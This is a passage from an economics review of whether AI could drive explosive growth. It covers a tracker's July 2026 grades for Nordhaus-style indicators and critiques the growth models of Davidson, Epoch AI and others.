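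The team adds growth in output and in labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and a measure called the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. It would reach 100% only if machines made the product and everything that goes into it without any labour, so a factory without workers still has a share below 100% if its suppliers employ miners and lorry drivers. The tracker follows this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share. Of the additions, it is the most relevant to the concern about full automation, because it could show one industry nearing that point while the national averages barely moved.

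The grades of 1 July 2026 were as follows:

| Indicator | Grade | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Earlier upward trend continued |
| Software and R&D as a share of private non-residential capital | Strong | Earlier upward trend continued |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of non-residential equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
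| Real interest rates | Mild | High, but not decisively outside the usual range |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Growth slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
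| Network-adjusted capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Primary energy consumption | Neutral | Growth around its average |

The team saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Only the grade for interest rates had changed since June, when it was neutral in the version published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

To grade an indicator, the team fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how far it normally deviates from that trend. They then simulate many paths for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has only fluctuated around its 2010 level since. The evidence is "strong" if the actual figure, averaged over a year, is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, "mild" if it is higher than 80% to 95% of them, and "contradictory" if it is in the bottom 20%.

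An indicator can therefore earn a "strong" grade just by continuing its pre-2019 trend. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, the capital share would rise by 7.5 points between 2010 and 2026. That could well count as strong evidence against a flat baseline, even though the trend had not changed. The team chose this approach because they regard the persistence of a trend as evidence. This is partly reasonable, since the model predicts a rising capital share, and a share that stopped rising would count against it. But a trend that takes the share to 80% around 2100 is no sign of a takeoff in the 2030s. Both "strong" grades reflect continuing trends, and the tracker doesn't separate a rise in the capital share caused by automation from one caused by housing or market power.

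Chance alone would also produce some positive grades. If every indicator were just fluctuating around its 2010 level, each would have a 20% chance of a "mild" or "strong" grade, so on average 2.4 of the 12 would get one. Six did, and none was graded "contradictory". Six is more than chance would usually produce, although the indicators overlap and two of the six are the continuing trends.

The recovery in information-processing equipment may be the most interesting change, because Nordhaus had found that its share of private capital fell between 1990 and 2012. It fits the data-centre boom that Federal Reserve economists describe in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They report that investment in data-centre buildings and in the chips and other equipment inside them has risen sharply, and that memory chips and other direct inputs have become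 more expensive. The tracker values equipment at current prices, so some of the recent gain could come from these higher prices, whereas in Nordhaus's model it would come from falling prices.

The same economists, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI had only a small effect on overall productivity growth. US productivity had picked up, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Effects on the labour market also appeared small and somewhat mixed. Adoption was growing fast, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Low use would explain a small effect on productivity even if AI were already very capable, so the productivity figures are better evidence of how far AI had spread by mid-2026 than of what it could do.

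## From reading trends to modelling full automation

Nordhaus asked whether trends in the US economy pointed towards a singularity. Most later analysts instead ask how fast the economy would grow if AI could do nearly all human work. Nordhaus could be right that the data showed no approaching takeoff even if the later analysts are right that machines able to replace workers would cause one.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in world output. For most of the past 10,000 years, he argues, more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output further, so growth sped up. This feedback loop stopped after about 1880, when families in developed countries had fewer children as they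 grew richer, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown by a steady 2% or so a year. AI systems that can do people's jobs would restore the loop, because an economy can spend extra output on building more of them. Davidson concedes that the early data are poor and that growth may instead have stepped up just once, around the Industrial Revolution.

### Epoch AI's case for explosive growth

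Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on this idea for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress and effects. Their argument from increasing returns uses two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A = constant × I^λ / A^φ

K covers all physical inputs, including AI workers, and A is now total factor productivity. I is spending on research. A positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates without limit if

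λ/φ + β > 1

Suppose the economy raises all its investment by 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from work on the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the extra research eventually raises A by about 3.2%. If doubling all physical inputs doubles output, β is one, and 10% more capital raises output by another 10%. Output rises by about 13% in total, so investment can then grow by more than the original 10%. The condition holds for any β above 0.68. It fails today because investment can't produce more workers. Capital's share of income, a little over 40% in the United States, therefore takes the place of β, and adding it to λ/φ gives only about 0.7.

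In theory, this is a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. But the condition does not establish when this would happen, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration could stop before growth reaches 30%.

Growth could also explode without any new technology, simply because companies build AI workers quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and estimate that matching it takes about $15,000 of computing. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy invests at least this fraction of its output:

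(cost per AI worker / $150,000)^0.7

At $15,000 that is 20%, in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

This estimate looks too low. The chip in their example costs $30,000 and could run 1.6 brains at the 40% utilisation they assume. That is nearly $19,000 per worker, or $37,500 with the three-year energy bill they add. The formula then requires a saving rate of 23% or 38% respectively. They also leave depreciation out of the estimate, although they assume that a chip lasts three years. By their own calculation, depreciation of 30% a year would double the required rate from 20% to 40%.

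The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters even more. At 10^16 operations a second, which the paper treats as a high-end figure, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, fast enough to cancel a tenfold difference in cost in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots, which AI workers would need for physical jobs.

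Even incomplete automation could bring a burst of growth. If people still did 10% of tasks, machines did the rest at almost no cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output would rise 100-fold. For growth to average 30% a year, that rise would have to happen within about 18 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They give 10–33% to each of five: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, difficulty getting AI systems to do what people intend, and errors in measuring output. The other four, which include physical limits and people's preference for human service, get 1–10% each. On regulation, they point out that England failed to stop machines and skilled workers from leaving between the 1780s and the 1840s. This is a weak precedent because England wanted to keep the technology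 for itself, not limit its use.

If the nine objections were independent, these ratings would imply a 9–57% chance that none of them prevents explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be correlated, which raises the chance, and settle on "about as likely as not", meaning 33–66%. In their discussion, this estimate is for this century and assumes that AI can do nearly all tasks. In their introduction, they give roughly even odds without that assumption, which makes sense only if they think such AI is likely by 2100. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, allowing for the possibility that sufficiently advanced AI never arrives.

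Epoch has since built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), which simulates the transition to full automation. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output and therefore investment. In the model, growth during the transition is 2 to 20 times its recent average of 3% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, and the world can automate most tasks within two decades. The model cannot show whether full automation is possible, because it assumes that enough computing power and innovation will automate any task.

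GATE's dates deserve little trust. Its default scenario has world output growing by 23% in 2027, as Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out, yet US growth was still around its average in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* acknowledges that the model needs calibrating with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, present GATE as a way to bring economists and AI practitioners closer together. The gap between them is wide. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

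### How far Nordhaus influenced this work

Davidson treats Nordhaus's tests as a partly convincing objection. He lowered his odds of explosive growth by 2040 because of them, but did not significantly change his odds for 2050–2100, because he was unsure how much warning such data give. He cites the 2021 article, although his summary matches the seven tests of 2015.

In an appendix, Davidson restates Nordhaus's model and adds a test that he likens to Nordhaus's. The test comes from a model in which research also uses capital, and growth accelerates without limit once capital's share passes about 75% in both production and research. Davidson thought this could happen by 2100. If the US capital share kept rising at the pace Nordhaus measured for the years since 2000, it would reach that level around 2090.

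Other authors also draw on Nordhaus. Trammell and Korinek cite him on wages, and the Stanford tracker adapts his indicators. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) contrasts its growth result with his. Erdil and Besiroglu do not cite Nordhaus. His ideas may have reached them through Davidson and the 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's review, both of which they cite, but their paper contains no evidence of this.

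They also cite Hanson, who modelled growth with machine intelligence in 2001, long before Nordhaus's paper. Hanson separated computers from other capital and assumed that their productivity doubles every two years. In his model, machines at first do only the jobs where their advantage is greatest, and later do most jobs. Davidson reports that growth in the model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year with full automation.

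### Technology and substitution in the newer models

| | Threshold | Source of technical progress | How capital replaces labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 20% a year | Machines improve at a fixed rate | Elasticity above one, which he tries to detect in past data |
| Davidson | 30% a year | Mainly research, which grows with output | AI raises the elasticity or automates tasks quickly |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% a year | Research, or none in the digital-worker calculation | AI does workers' jobs, by assumption |
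| Farboodi and colleagues | Infinite output at a finite date | Data that production generates | Perfectly within each task, but tasks may replace each other poorly |

The difference between 20% and 30% matters little, because growth rises from one to the other in only about nine years in the solution of Nordhaus's model given earlier.

Substitution matters much more. Nordhaus looked for an elasticity of substitution above one in data from a time when machines could not do most jobs. Trammell and Korinek accept that it is not above one today, but think rapid growth will probably come eventually, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". They argue that wages rise over time, so if a machine that can do a worker's job is possible at any price, workers will eventually become expensive enough to make it worth building. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States imply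 about $390,000 of capital per worker and give labour 70% of income. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, these figures make such a machine worth building at any price below roughly $900,000. This rough estimate suggests that the main obstacle is making a machine that can do the job at all.

Trammell and Korinek also suggest in their review that automation could explain why labour's productivity may have risen faster than capital's, as Nordhaus's data imply if the elasticity is below one. When machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, workers move to the other half, and each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. In an equation for the whole economy, this looks like a rise in labour's productivity. An elasticity below one in past data is therefore compatible with steady progress towards full automation.

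Farboodi and colleagues build a model in which this progress leads to an explosion in output. Production generates data, which make machines better at the tasks they already do and allow them to take over others. Tasks can be poor substitutes for each other, so capital and labour need never be gross substitutes in the economy as a whole. Output still becomes infinite at a finite date if the capital stock can also grow, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. But the model assumes that machines with enough data can do any task, and the result would not hold if they could never do some essential task. Workers also fare much worse than in Nordhaus's simulations, where wages grow ever faster. In this model wages eventually stagnate, because the loss of tasks to machines cancels the gains from higher productivity.

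Automating research without automating production would probably do less. Using Bloom's estimate, Trammell and Korinek find that, after a possible temporary surge, it raises long-run technological growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. The estimates for computer chips and AI software are far more favourable, so research concentrated there might still set off an explosion.

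The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on models in which output can keep pace with capital. A small departure from that assumption changes the result. If land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives steady growth at 20 times the rate of TFP growth. With TFP growing at 1% a year, as it did in Nordhaus's data for 2000–14, the economy would grow by 20% a year, enough to reach Nordhaus's threshold but not Davidson's.

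The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower acceleration. They find that within individual US tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's, which supports Nordhaus's view that machines improve faster than people. But output is limited by "weak links", the tasks still done by workers, whose productivity grows slowly. In their model, output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would be without the acceleration, even though both production and research are gradually automated. The gain by 2040 amounts to about a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth a year from 2025. That is as large as the measurement error Nordhaus allowed for in digital goods, so his tests could easily miss the acceleration.
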